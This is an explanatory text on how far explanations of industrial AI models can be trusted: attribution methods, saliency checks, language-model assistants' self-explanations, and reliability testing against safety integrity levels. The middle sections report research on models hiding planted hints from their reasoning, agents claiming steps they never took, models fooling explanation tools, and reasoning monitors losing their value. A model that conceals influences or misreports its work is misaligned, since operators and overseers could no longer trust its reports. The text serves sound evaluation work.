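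For images, the right comparison is less obvious. Integrated Gradients follows the network's score along a straight path from a baseline image to the real one, and multiplies each pixel's average effect along the way by the pixel's total change. If the baseline is a black image, black pixels do not change, so a black crack in a casting would get no credit even if the network depended on it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) found in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that results from Integrated Gradients varied with the baseline, and that choosing the right one in advance requires detailed knowledge of the data and the model. An engineer can at least try several baselines and discard any conclusion that holds for only one of them.

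### Second opinions and duplicate sensors

A planner who doubts a SHAP explanation might compare it with one from LIME, a common alternative. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the scores. The weights describe how the score responds to small changes around the original input, whereas SHAP divides the difference between the score and a baseline among the input features. Because the two methods measure different things, their explanations can disagree without either being wrong.

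*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) named the problem of explanation methods disagreeing with each other. Of the data scientists interviewed for the paper, 84 percent said they ran into this problem in their daily work. The paper called for principled measures to identify the reliable explanation when two conflict. In 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues still described the lack of agreement among methods as a fundamental open challenge.

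*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more often. This would make the explanations less confusing, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. It is often better to decide what you want to know before choosing a tool. If a maintenance planner wants to know whether the model would still have recommended an inspection had the vibration been normal, she can enter a normal vibration reading and run the model again, without an explanation method such as SHAP or LIME.

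Explanations are harder to verify with industrial data because many sensors measure almost the same thing. Suppose a bearing has two vibration sensors whose readings rise and fall together. Depending on the random numbers training starts with, the model could rely mainly on one sensor or the other and predict equally well either way.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of nearly redundant inputs by overall importance can be faithful, stable and complete. If a model relies more on the left of two such sensors, and relies more on the right one after the supplier retrains it, a faithful ranking has to change. A stable ranking has to stay the same, so it will be wrong about one version of the model unless it declares a tie, which makes it incomplete. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. *Reliable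 Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) shows that SHAP can treat two nearly redundant inputs inconsistently.

Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models and averaging their SHAP values, which reduced ranking reversals to below 1 percent. The average helps an engineer see which measurements matter for predicting failures. It is less useful for explaining last night's score, because the plant runs only one of those models, and that model may really depend on the left sensor. The planner needs to know about that dependence if the sensor comes loose. For a single score, grouping the two sensors and reporting one contribution for vibration at that bearing may be enough.

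### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test for heatmaps, also called saliency maps, that needs neither an answer key nor a fill. A network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold everything it has learned from its training data. The test replaces these weights with random ones, all at once or one layer at a time, and produces the heatmap again. If the heatmap looks much the same as before, it cannot be explaining what the network learned.

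A companion test trains a second network on the same pictures with shuffled labels, which leaves no real pattern to learn, and compares its heatmaps with those of the original network. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that in these tests, the heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, two methods that had done well on other measures, did not depend on the weights or the training data.

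A heatmap that outlines an object's edges can look like a convincing explanation even if it doesn't depend on the network. For example, given a photograph of a cracked casting, a simple edge detector would trace the crack whether or not the network had responded to the crack.

Later work made it less certain whether particular methods fail the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task and the data. Guided Backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a network designed to be easier to interpret, and the heatmaps changed greatly when the weights were changed.

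Passing the randomisation test proves little, since a program that coloured pixels at random would also produce a different picture each time. In the wafer audit, the Grad-CAM blobs appeared in different places for ResNet18 and DenseNet121, so they probably did depend on the weights, but they were no better than a random order at finding the pixels that mattered. The test is best used to reject a method quickly before running more time-consuming tests.

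### Explanations designed to mislead

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that someone who controls a model can deliberately make both tools give misleading explanations of it. This is possible because the tools test the model partly on artificial inputs, where it may behave differently than in ordinary use. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites later research showing that such explanations are also hard to audit afterwards.

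*SHLIME* (2025) is one attempt at an explanation tool that is more resistant to deception. A buyer who suspects deception gains little by running the supplier's tool again, because the deception is in the model. An engineer can learn more by comparing the model's scores on pairs of real plant records that are alike except for the input in question, although it is difficult to find enough close pairs. The model scores these records as it does in service, so a dependence that affects its everyday decisions is hard to hide.

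A supplier can also mislead without tampering with the model, by trying several methods, baselines and fills and showing only the best-looking picture in a sales presentation. Picard and colleagues warn that the choice of fill can favour particular methods in the deletion test. A buyer can guard against selective reporting by asking the supplier to commit to a method, baseline and fill before producing any results.

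### What an attribution cannot establish

Even with better tools and honest suppliers, there would still be a mathematical limit on using attributions to predict how a small change in an input would change the score, which engineers often want to know. Bilodeau and colleagues proved this limit for a large family of methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

Three hypothetical models each use vibration as their only input. Past readings were evenly split among 4, 8 and 12 millimetres per second, and last night's reading was 8. With a single input, SHAP calculates vibration's contribution as the model's score for last night's reading minus its average score over past readings.

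| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at 4 mm/s | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Score at 8 mm/s | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Score at 12 mm/s | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Average score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Contribution of vibration at 8 mm/s | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

Vibration has the same contribution in models A and B, but more vibration raises A's score and lowers B's. Model C's score always rises with vibration, yet the contribution is negative. Each contribution is the correct difference between last night's score and the average, but it doesn't show whether more vibration would raise or lower the score. If C's score at 12 had been 0.7, its average would have been 0.6 and vibration's contribution would have been zero, although vibration is the only input. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives further cases in which SHAP assigns zero to the only relevant input,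 including one where the model's output changes continuously.

The general theorem has four main conditions. The attribution method must be complete, meaning that the contributions add up to the difference between the score and its average over the baseline. It must also be linear, meaning that when a model is a sum of one-input functions, each input gets the contribution it would get from its own function alone. The baseline must include values outside the small range the engineer is asking about. Finally, the set of possible models must be rich enough that a model can behave one way inside that range and quite differently outside it, which is true of neural networks of moderate size.

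Suppose an engineer uses only the contributions to decide whether the score rises with vibration. Call her guaranteed chance of recognising a rising score the sensitivity, and her guaranteed chance of recognising one that does not rise the specificity. Under these conditions:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

She could reach the same limit by tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 for each.

These guarantees are for the least favourable model, which real training may rarely produce. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for one very simple family of curves, the sign of the contribution is wrong in a quarter to a half of cases on average. They also trained networks on five tables of data and three sets of images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method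 did well on the images. The image result is less relevant to everyday use because the experiments tested single pixels, whereas an inspector looks at whole regions.

The theorem leaves several things possible. If a model is a plain weighted sum, attribution methods generally recover its behaviour correctly. For a sufficiently small change, the gradient is reliable. For larger changes, an engineer can run the model many times with different values of the input and see what happens. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how often this would detect a dependence:

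sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (L × δ))ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest change in output that matters, δ is the range over which the input varies, L is the steepest rate at which the output can change, and n is the number of runs. If a change of 0.01 in the output matters, the input varies by 0.05, and L is 1, each run has a 40 percent chance of revealing a dependence. Five runs give a sensitivity of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 percent, with no false detections. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several inputs may act only in combination. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs for ten inputs, which is manageable for a small compressor model and could be slow for a large one. The calculation also requires a known limit on how steeply the output can change, which many suppliers may not have.

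Günther and colleagues (revised November 2026) examine how simple a model must be before a user can learn anything new from an explanation. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the score alone leaves possible. By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Such a tree can give every other case its own branch, so the same SHAP values are compatible with any predictions on any finite list of other cases. A tree with at most ten levels of questions has no more than 1,024 outcomes and cannot always do this, so SHAP becomes informative.

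Gradients are similarly informative only if the model's slope cannot change too abruptly. If two inputs are always equal, as with duplicate sensors, SHAP can be uninformative even for quite simple models, because its calculation uses combinations that never occur, such as a high reading on one sensor and a low reading on the other.

Günther and colleagues count an explanation as informative if it rules out even a small set of possibilities. This low standard makes their negative results more striking than their positive ones. They suggest supplying extra information with an explanation, such as a guarantee that the model's output is stable around the case being explained. This gives a buyer something concrete to ask for, because a supplier can limit the depth of a tree or the steepness of a network during design.

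Another option is an anchor, a rule that describes a group of cases with the same decision. For example, the model might recommend an inspection whenever vibration is above 9 and temperature is above 95. Günther and colleagues show that a rule with no exceptions is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, but a rule that holds for only 99 percent of cases is not, because the exceptions could be anywhere. An engineer can confirm that a rule has no exceptions by reading the branches of a short decision tree. Testing a neural network on a thousand readings may turn up an exception, but it can't prove that the rule always holds.

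## When a language model explains itself

A planner needs a separate tool such as SHAP to find out why a risk score jumped. If the system is a language model, she can ask it directly and get a fluent answer, which is easy to mistake for the kind of explanation SHAP gives.

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, calculating from all the text so far what is likely to come next. When someone asks "Why did you advise that?", the question and the earlier advice become part of that text and the same model carries on writing, so the reason it gives is more output from the system that produced the advice. That reason may correctly describe the computation behind the advice, but nothing in the way the model writes it guarantees this. An attribution may be hard to interpret, but it has a fixed relation to what the model computed, because a program calculates it from the model's scores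 or internal values.

*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the question "How did the algorithm decide?" with "Why does this make sense?" It argues that practitioners such as nurses often need an answer to the second question, which language models are good at writing. A maintenance planner may well prefer that kind of answer too. In ISO's terms, however, it may be only a justification, which gives good grounds for the advice whether or not the model used them. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) warns that plausible explanations can take the place of evidence.

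### What an assistant can show for its advice

Suppose a low-flow alarm sounds on a cooling-water pump. Low flow can overheat the pump because the liquid carries heat away. The operator asks a language model assistant, which advises running the pump for another 30 minutes while a crew prepares the standby, and cites section 4.2 of the plant's pump procedure. The pump also has an automatic trip that works without the assistant, since official guidance advises against using language models for safety decisions.

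The assistant could support its advice with four kinds of record:

| Record | In the pump example | What an outsider can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited sources | Section 4.2 of the procedure | Whether the section exists, is current, supports the advice and applies to this pump | Whether it influenced the advice |
| Record of actions | A log of the documents opened and sensors read | Whether each step happened and what data came back | How the model used the data |
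| Visible reasoning | Text written before the advice, comparing the alarm with the procedure | Whether the facts and logic are right | Whether it omits something that mattered |
| Justification afterwards | A paragraph written in reply to "why?" | Whether the facts and logic are right | Whether it describes how the model reached the advice |

The operator can check the citation by opening the procedure. If section 4.2 does allow 30 minutes at low flow for this pump, the procedure supports the advice, which may be all she needs. But the check doesn't show whether the model based its advice on section 4.2. Perhaps she mentioned in her question that production needs the pump until the end of the shift, and the model gave the answer she seemed to want, then cited a passage that supported it.

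An engineer can learn more by experiment. In a test copy of the procedure, she changes section 4.2 to forbid running at low flow, then submits the operator's question again with everything else unchanged. Because the same request can produce different answers, she has to run both versions many times. If the advice stays the same, section 4.2 probably did not determine it. If the advice changes, the section affects it, but the remark about production may have mattered too, so she should also try removing that. These tests require the plant to have kept the original question, documents, sensor data and model version.

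The log is the most dependable of these records if ordinary software writes it as the actions happen. A log that the model writes itself is just more generated text. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format in which each recommendation lists its diagnosis, evidence, completed checks and required authority. A separate program then compares these with the plant's data and rules. The format separates the diagnosis from the recommended action because a model can correctly identify a cooling failure and still recommend something that breaks a procedure or relies on a suspect flow reading.

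People also have to check the model's output. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts reviewed a model's answers to questions about research papers. They rarely noticed invented citation details until they had a list of errors to look for. One expert caught a mistake only because the model had gotten that expert's own name wrong.

### Invented steps and real steps that do not apply

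Language models can give very good maintenance advice. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tested how well 29 of them recommend an action after a monitoring rule triggers. In a small comparison with engineering practitioners, leading models correctly answered 10 of the 12 questions that none of the practitioners got right. But a capable model can still cite the wrong thing or misreport what it did.

*DiagFlowBench* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) tested citations like the one in the pump example. The study turned 50 troubleshooting flowcharts from a manufacturer into 1,676 conversations between an operator and an assistant. In half of these, the operator mentions something the flowchart does not cover, such as an unlisted symptom. The assistant should then recognise the gap and ask for clarification, redirect the operator or escalate. The ten models invented a step in only 2.2 to 8.6 percent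 of these cases, but in 15.7 to 67.4 percent they chose a real step that did not apply. Most of the models were older or small, so the best current ones may do better.

Software that only checks whether a cited step exists will catch invented steps but miss real ones that are misapplied. If the operator had also reported a grinding noise, section 4.2 might still contain exactly what the assistant claimed, but it might be meant for a healthy pump. She would have to read the section to check whether it applies to her pump's condition.

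Models also misreport their own work. Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, examined 225 recorded runs in which teams of language-model agents carried out industrial maintenance tasks. Human reviewers found at least one hallucination in 68.3 percent of the runs, with rates from 52.4 to 81.0 percent across six models. The study defined hallucination broadly, including faulty logic and agents acting outside their role, so the figure is not a rate of invented facts. It also counted references to results that no earlier step had produced and claims to have completed steps that were absent from the record. The operator can catch these last two kinds of error by comparing the assistant's claims with the log.

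The tasks came from *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a test collection built around data-centre cooling equipment. One task is to forecast a chiller's energy use. The chiller had not been running, and its power reading had been zero for days, so the correct response is that there is not enough data. A forecast would be wrong even if it were fluent and came with a convincing reason. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) reports that, on a larger version of the collection, failures are concentrated in tasks that require counting across documents or combining several data sources.

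Good results do not show that a model's stated reason was right, either. In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) let language models supervise a simulated chemical plant by changing its settings within limits. With the main model supervising, the plant had no emergency shutdowns in 39 test episodes, but the model's final diagnosis was correct in only 26. A simple program with nine fixed rules also avoided every shutdown, but its final diagnosis was correct in only 3. Across all four model configurations, the models intervened in 40 of the 60 episodes where the right decision was to do nothing.

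### Planting a hint

Researchers usually cannot know everything that influenced a model's answer, but they can add one influence themselves and see whether the model mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the change. The researchers then look for the hint in the model's reasoning.

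In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this approach to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that cues such as a suggested answer could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, applied the approach to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Its researchers planted six types of hint in exam questions, including an expert's opinion and an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 percent. The reasoning tended to be longer when it left the hint out, so a long, careful-looking explanation may still omit what changed the answer.

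Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are publicly available, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model mentioned the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of cases, depending on the model. Among the types of hint, the rate was lowest, at 35.5 percent, for the claim that the model had given the same answer before, and it was 53.9 percent for a professor's opinion. A control room has similar hints, such as the previous shift's advice or a senior engineer's view, and an assistant might follow them while citing only the procedure.

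The rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1's rate in this experiment was 74.8 percent, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's, probably in part because the hints were more explicit. The judge matters too. One language model that read the reasoning found a mention of the hint in 69.7 percent of all cases, while a combination of keyword search and three other models found one in 82.6 percent. If a supplier claims that in 90 percent of cases its assistant discloses what influenced it, the figure therefore means little unless the supplier also describes the hints and the judge.

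More recent models also follow simple hints without mentioning them. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received 60 graduate-level science questions that it could already answer correctly at least half the time. To allow for ordinary mistakes, Dhoot and colleagues calculated:

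unmentioned influence = share of answers that follow the hint without mentioning it − share that pick the same option with no hint

When the wrong answer appeared plainly in the question's metadata, the result was above zero for every model, from 0.03 for two of them to 0.38 for GPT-5.5.

They then replaced the plain answer with a small calculation. One such hint is the remainder when X + D is divided by 4, with the letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder is 2, and the hint points to option C. For most models, unmentioned influence fell close to zero, and for GPT-5.5 it fell to 0.05. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints, but its reasoning nearly always showed the calculation. This is probably because a model often has to write out intermediate steps in its reasoning to solve a harder problem. Dhoot and colleagues note that models may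 also be less likely to follow a hint once they have to reason about it.

Advice about the pump may not need such working, because comparing one flow reading with one line of a procedure is easy. The model may therefore settle on its advice without writing down what decided it. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites research by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who tried to predict from a model's internal values whether it would use a hint. Their predictions, made before the model had written any reasoning, were as good as those of another language model that read all of the reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also cites evidence that models often continue to write reasoning long after settling on an answer.

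The final answer usually reveals less than the reasoning. Using the same 12-model experiment, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words connected with the hint in 10,506 cases where the model chose the hinted answer:

| Where words connected with the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
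| Neither | 11.8% |

These figures are rough, because some of the search words, such as "source" and "consistent", are common in any reasoning. Even so, an operator who sees only the final answer will miss much of what she could learn from the reasoning. A buyer should ask whether the supplier stores the full reasoning text and lets customers read it.

### Reading the reasoning for errors

Reasoning text can reveal a mistake even when it is incomplete. If the assistant's reasoning puts the pump's minimum flow at 40 cubic metres an hour but the manual lists 60, the operator has good grounds to reject the advice, even if she can't tell how much that number affected it. Finding no error is much weaker evidence that the advice is sound, since the text may omit whatever did affect it.

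The hint experiments support this use, since words connected with the hint appeared in the reasoning in about 88 percent of cases. Dhoot and colleagues also found that models often wrote out calculations they could have done without writing anything. They warn that this habit could disappear if developers train models against a system that monitors their reasoning. Models also differ in how much they need to write out steps. On hints that involved multiplying large numbers, writing out the steps improved Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 percentage points, while most of the other models depended on it much more. An operator therefore can't assume that reasoning text will be as revealing after the supplier changes the model.

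In a study of industrial tasks, Badave and colleagues found that a simple rating of whether a run's reasoning was clear and justified separated runs with hallucinations from those without better than any classifier they trained. The rating scored 0.908 and the best classifier 0.689, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Each run was rated at its end, so the result shows that reasoning text can help a reviewer afterwards, but not that it would have given a warning in time.

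In Alhazmi's chemical plant, three of the 156 episodes ended in an emergency shutdown, and in each one the model had recorded a wrong diagnosis hours earlier. In one, it reported a sticking valve when the problem was the mix of chemicals entering the reactor. An engineer who read that diagnosis would have had time to question it. But the main model's final diagnosis was also wrong in 13 episodes that ended without a shutdown, so an engineer who intervened at every wrong diagnosis would often have intervened when the plant was in no danger of shutting down.

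Since people can't read everything, some designs have a language model review the advice instead. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) compared this kind of review with checking the cited evidence against a trusted record of measurements and alarms. They had small models respond to 20 fault scenarios in a simulated plant. With Llama 3.2 3B, the plant stopped in 13 scenarios when neither check was used, 15 when a second call to the same model reviewed the advice, and 7 when the evidence was checked. For three other models, the results differed much less between setups, and for one of them the evidence checks led to an extra stop. Each combination of model and setup ran only once per scenario.

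Part of Llama's improvement may have come from having to fill in a structured form. When a single pump failed, the model took no action without the checks, but with them it started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes. The evidence checks cannot predict what an action will do to the plant. For the low-flow alarm, they could confirm that the assistant cited a real reading and followed the required steps, but an engineer would still have to work out whether the pump can run safely at that flow for 30 minutes.

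## What reliability means, and how much testing can show

An engineer can check one piece of the assistant's advice by working out whether the cooling-water pump can run safely for 30 minutes. But before the plant relies on the assistant's next hundred answers, or on next year's compressor scores, someone has to estimate how often they will be wrong. That estimate requires a record of past results and a precise definition of failure.

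### Reliability and its neighbours

Reliability is the probability that a system does its required task without failure, for a stated time or number of uses, under stated conditions. A reliability figure means little unless all of these are specified. For example, "99 percent reliable" could describe an emergency shutdown system that misses one in a hundred dangerous pressure rises, or a controller that runs without failure on 99 of every 100 night shifts.

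Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the right measure of reliability depends on the system's job. They suggest the probability of failure on demand for a shutdown system that rarely acts, and failures per hour for a system that controls a dangerous process all the time. They also point out that the "reliability of software" is its reliability in a particular environment, and that two users of the same program can have very different experiences of it.

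Suppliers usually quote test accuracy, the share of right answers on a stored set of cases. Suppose the compressor model scores 98 percent on recordings from machines at steady load. At a plant that starts and stops its compressor several times a day, the model may raise a false alarm at every start, which would make it unreliable there despite its high test accuracy.

Robustness is how well a model keeps working when something disturbs its inputs, such as noise or dirt on a lens. A casting-inspection camera that fails whenever the light dims is not robust, but it can be very reliable in a sealed box if the crew replaces the lamp on schedule. A compressor model's scores can stay steady through heavy sensor noise, but the model is still unreliable if it misses every lubrication fault because its training data contained none.

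A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often the predicted event happens, so that about a fifth of the machines with a score of 0.2 go on to fail. If one compressor in a hundred fails each month, a model that gives every compressor a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which one to open. Another model might give 0.6 to every failing machine and 0.4 to every healthy one. Those scores are badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.5 would sort the machines without error.

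Safety means freedom from unacceptable harm. A press that closes on time in every cycle is reliable, but it is unsafe if it closes when an operator's hand is inside. A trip that shuts down a healthy compressor every week may hurt nobody, even though it is unreliable and expensive. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that AI in a safety-critical plant is often a reliability problem. If a separate conventional function protects the plant, strange behaviour by an AI controller will usually trigger that function, and the plant will lose production.

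The two properties are still connected. If a trip fails once in 1,000 demands and the pressure becomes dangerous once a year, an unprotected emergency should occur about once in 1,000 years. If a poor controller makes the pressure dangerous 100 times a year, an unprotected emergency should occur about once every ten years, even though the trip is the same.

### Rare faults and false alarms

As with the fleet of 700 machines, when faults are rare, most alarms can be false, even if the detector did well in its supplier's test. Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 95 percent of faulty readings (its sensitivity) and for 5 percent of healthy ones. If the supplier tested it on equal numbers of faulty and healthy readings, 95 percent of its alarms in that test were correct.

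In the plant, one reading in 1,000 comes from a faulty machine. Out of 100,000 readings, 100 are faulty, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 healthy readings:

share of alarms that are right = 95 / (95 + 4,995) = 1.9 percent

The detector is exactly as good as it was in the supplier's test. Only the mix of readings has changed. The general formula, with s for the sensitivity, f for the false positive rate and b for the share of readings that are faulty, is:

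share of alarms that are right = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Better sensitivity hardly helps, since a detector that caught all 100 faults would still be right in only 2.0 percent of its alarms. For half of its alarms to be right, it could flag no more than about one healthy reading in 1,000. The planner could also wait for two alarms in a row, which would raise the share of correct alarms to about 27 percent if the errors were independent. Often they aren't, because a loose sensor will usually spoil both readings.

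### Safety integrity levels

For safety functions, engineers set numerical limits on dangerous failures. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs.

| Level | Probability of dangerous failure per demand, for a function needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for a function needed more often or continuously |
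|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A safety integrity level applies to the whole safety function. For a pressure trip, the sensor, the logic and the valve share one allowed probability of failure, so a model that provides the logic can account for only part of it.

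Engineers can calculate failure rates for worn valves and burnt-out circuits from records of similar parts. Software does not wear out, and its failures come from design mistakes, so IEC 61508 mainly prescribes methods for developing and checking it, including statistical testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends such testing for software at SIL 4, but also recognises that ultra-high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way.

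### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose an engineer wants to show that a trip fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. She does not know the true probability of failure, p. The chance of success on one demand is 1 − p, and the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), start from the same formula. She wants a run so long that a trip with a p of 0.001 or worse would get through it at most 5 percent of the time:

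(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.001, the answer is 2,995 demands, and for small p it is close to 3/p. Showing that a trip is within the SIL 1 limit takes 29 demands without a failure, SIL 2 takes 299, and SIL 4 takes nearly 30,000.

If the pressure becomes dangerous twelve times a year, 2,995 demands take 250 years. (IEC 61508 would grade a function used this often by its failure rate per hour, but the arithmetic is the same.) For a function that works continuously and may fail only once in a billion hours, the engineer needs about three billion hours, or 340,000 years. Running many copies at once shortens the time in proportion, but a fleet the size of Equinor's would still need nearly 490 years if all 700 machines ran the same function in similar conditions.

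The 95 percent means that a trip at or beyond the limit would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing. It does not mean that a trip which passes has a 95 percent chance of being good enough. Good trips can also fail the test. One that fails once in 5,000 demands, five times better than required, has a 45 percent chance of at least one failure in 2,995 demands. If the engineer keeps testing the same trip unchanged after one failure, she needs about 4,740 demands in total with no second failure.

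She does not have to wait for real emergencies. If she can send the trip a simulated one every minute, she will finish in 50 hours. Butler and Finelli calculate how long such testing would take for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over ten hours, if each test takes a tenth of a second. On average, the first failure would appear after 1.14 million years of testing if the system processes ten inputs a second, 32 years if it processes one an hour, and 16 days if it processes one a month.

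They don't think this helps much with real-time control, because slower systems usually spend longer on each input and somebody has to judge whether each answer was right. It can save time for an emergency trip with few demands, but the simulated emergencies have to resemble the ones the plant will actually have, and the tests will leave out any that nobody thought of.

### What the calculation assumes

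Test results count as separate trials only if they are independent, and readings from the same fault are not. The recordings from the Porto metro's air unit contain just three faults. Catching all three would establish, at 95 percent confidence, only that a model misses fewer than 63 percent of faults, even if it also classified many thousands of readings correctly.

The test conditions must also match those of use, in kind and in frequency. Littlewood and Strigini explain that engineers cannot use the usual shortcut of testing under harsher conditions, because software has no equivalent of "load" that covers every way it can fail. A beam that holds twice its working load will also hold the working load, but software failures come from particular combinations of inputs. For example, a compressor model that works at 90 and 110 percent of normal load may still fail at 100 percent with one valve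 half closed.

After testing ends, drift can make a model's inputs differ from those it was tested on. A different grade of oil, a rebuilt bearing or an update to a camera's image processing can cause this even if the model stays the same. The 2,995 successes then show only how the model performed under the plant's earlier conditions.

Retraining changes the system itself, and may alter every parameter in a network. Littlewood and Strigini argue that even a small fix to ordinary software can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the program. Confidence in the fix has to come from running the program again for a long time without failure. Terrosi and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, describe a conflict between safety engineers, who change a critical system as little as possible and document each change, and machine-learning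 developers, who accept frequent changes and have no documentation of them that could directly support verification.

If a supplier retrains the trip's model every month and the plant has twelve demands a year, each version faces about one demand. One success alone shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure probability is below 95 percent. To claim more, the supplier has to argue that evidence from the old version applies to the new one, or repeat the simulated tests for each version.

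### The 1993 arguments

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini recalled that they wrote their earlier paper because they were troubled by extreme reliability requirements. Airliner systems were required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and a safety-critical processor on urban trains less than one in a trillion hours. The airliner requirement is defensible, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have roughly a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

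Littlewood and Strigini prefer Bayesian statistics, which start from a person's existing belief and revise it as evidence comes in. For someone with no useful prior belief, they derive a simple result. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. To have even odds that it will run for a billion hours without failing, you would first have to watch it do so for a billion hours.

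Finding and fixing faults does not solve this problem. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the debugging trends of six programs to the reliability needed for aircraft control. If the trends held, which is a generous assumption, finding the last bug necessary to reach that level would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

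A developer's good record is weak evidence when it is short. If ten earlier products all met the requirement, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of 11/12 that the next one will too. The one in twelve chance that the next one won't is far too high for a requirement measured in billionths.

Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If the versions failed independently, three mediocre programs could form a highly reliable system. In experiments, voting helped much less than independence would imply, because some inputs are harder than others, and an input that defeats one version is more likely to defeat the rest. Mathematical proof has a different weakness. It covers a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

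Extremely reliable software may still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. They argue that nobody could have known this before the switches had been in service for a long time. They recommend designing plants so that no single piece of software has to be that reliable, and cite UK nuclear guidelines under which no one could assume a failure probability lower than one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software.

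Both papers address the most demanding requirements, and their arguments are strongest at SIL 4 and for systems that run continuously. A plant that needs a failure probability below one in 100 can demonstrate it with 299 failure-free trials, so the papers don't support the claim, sometimes drawn from them, that testing is pointless. Winther and Fredriksen (2025) still rely on both papers when they conclude that testing alone cannot provide enough assurance for safety-critical AI.

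### Starting with some confidence

Engineers usually have some evidence of a system's reliability before testing begins, because they know how it was built and how similar systems have performed. Littlewood and Strigini accept this, but their example shows the limits of relying on such evidence. If you test for only 1,000 hours and want to conclude that the system has an even chance of running a million hours without failure, you must more or less believe that before you start.

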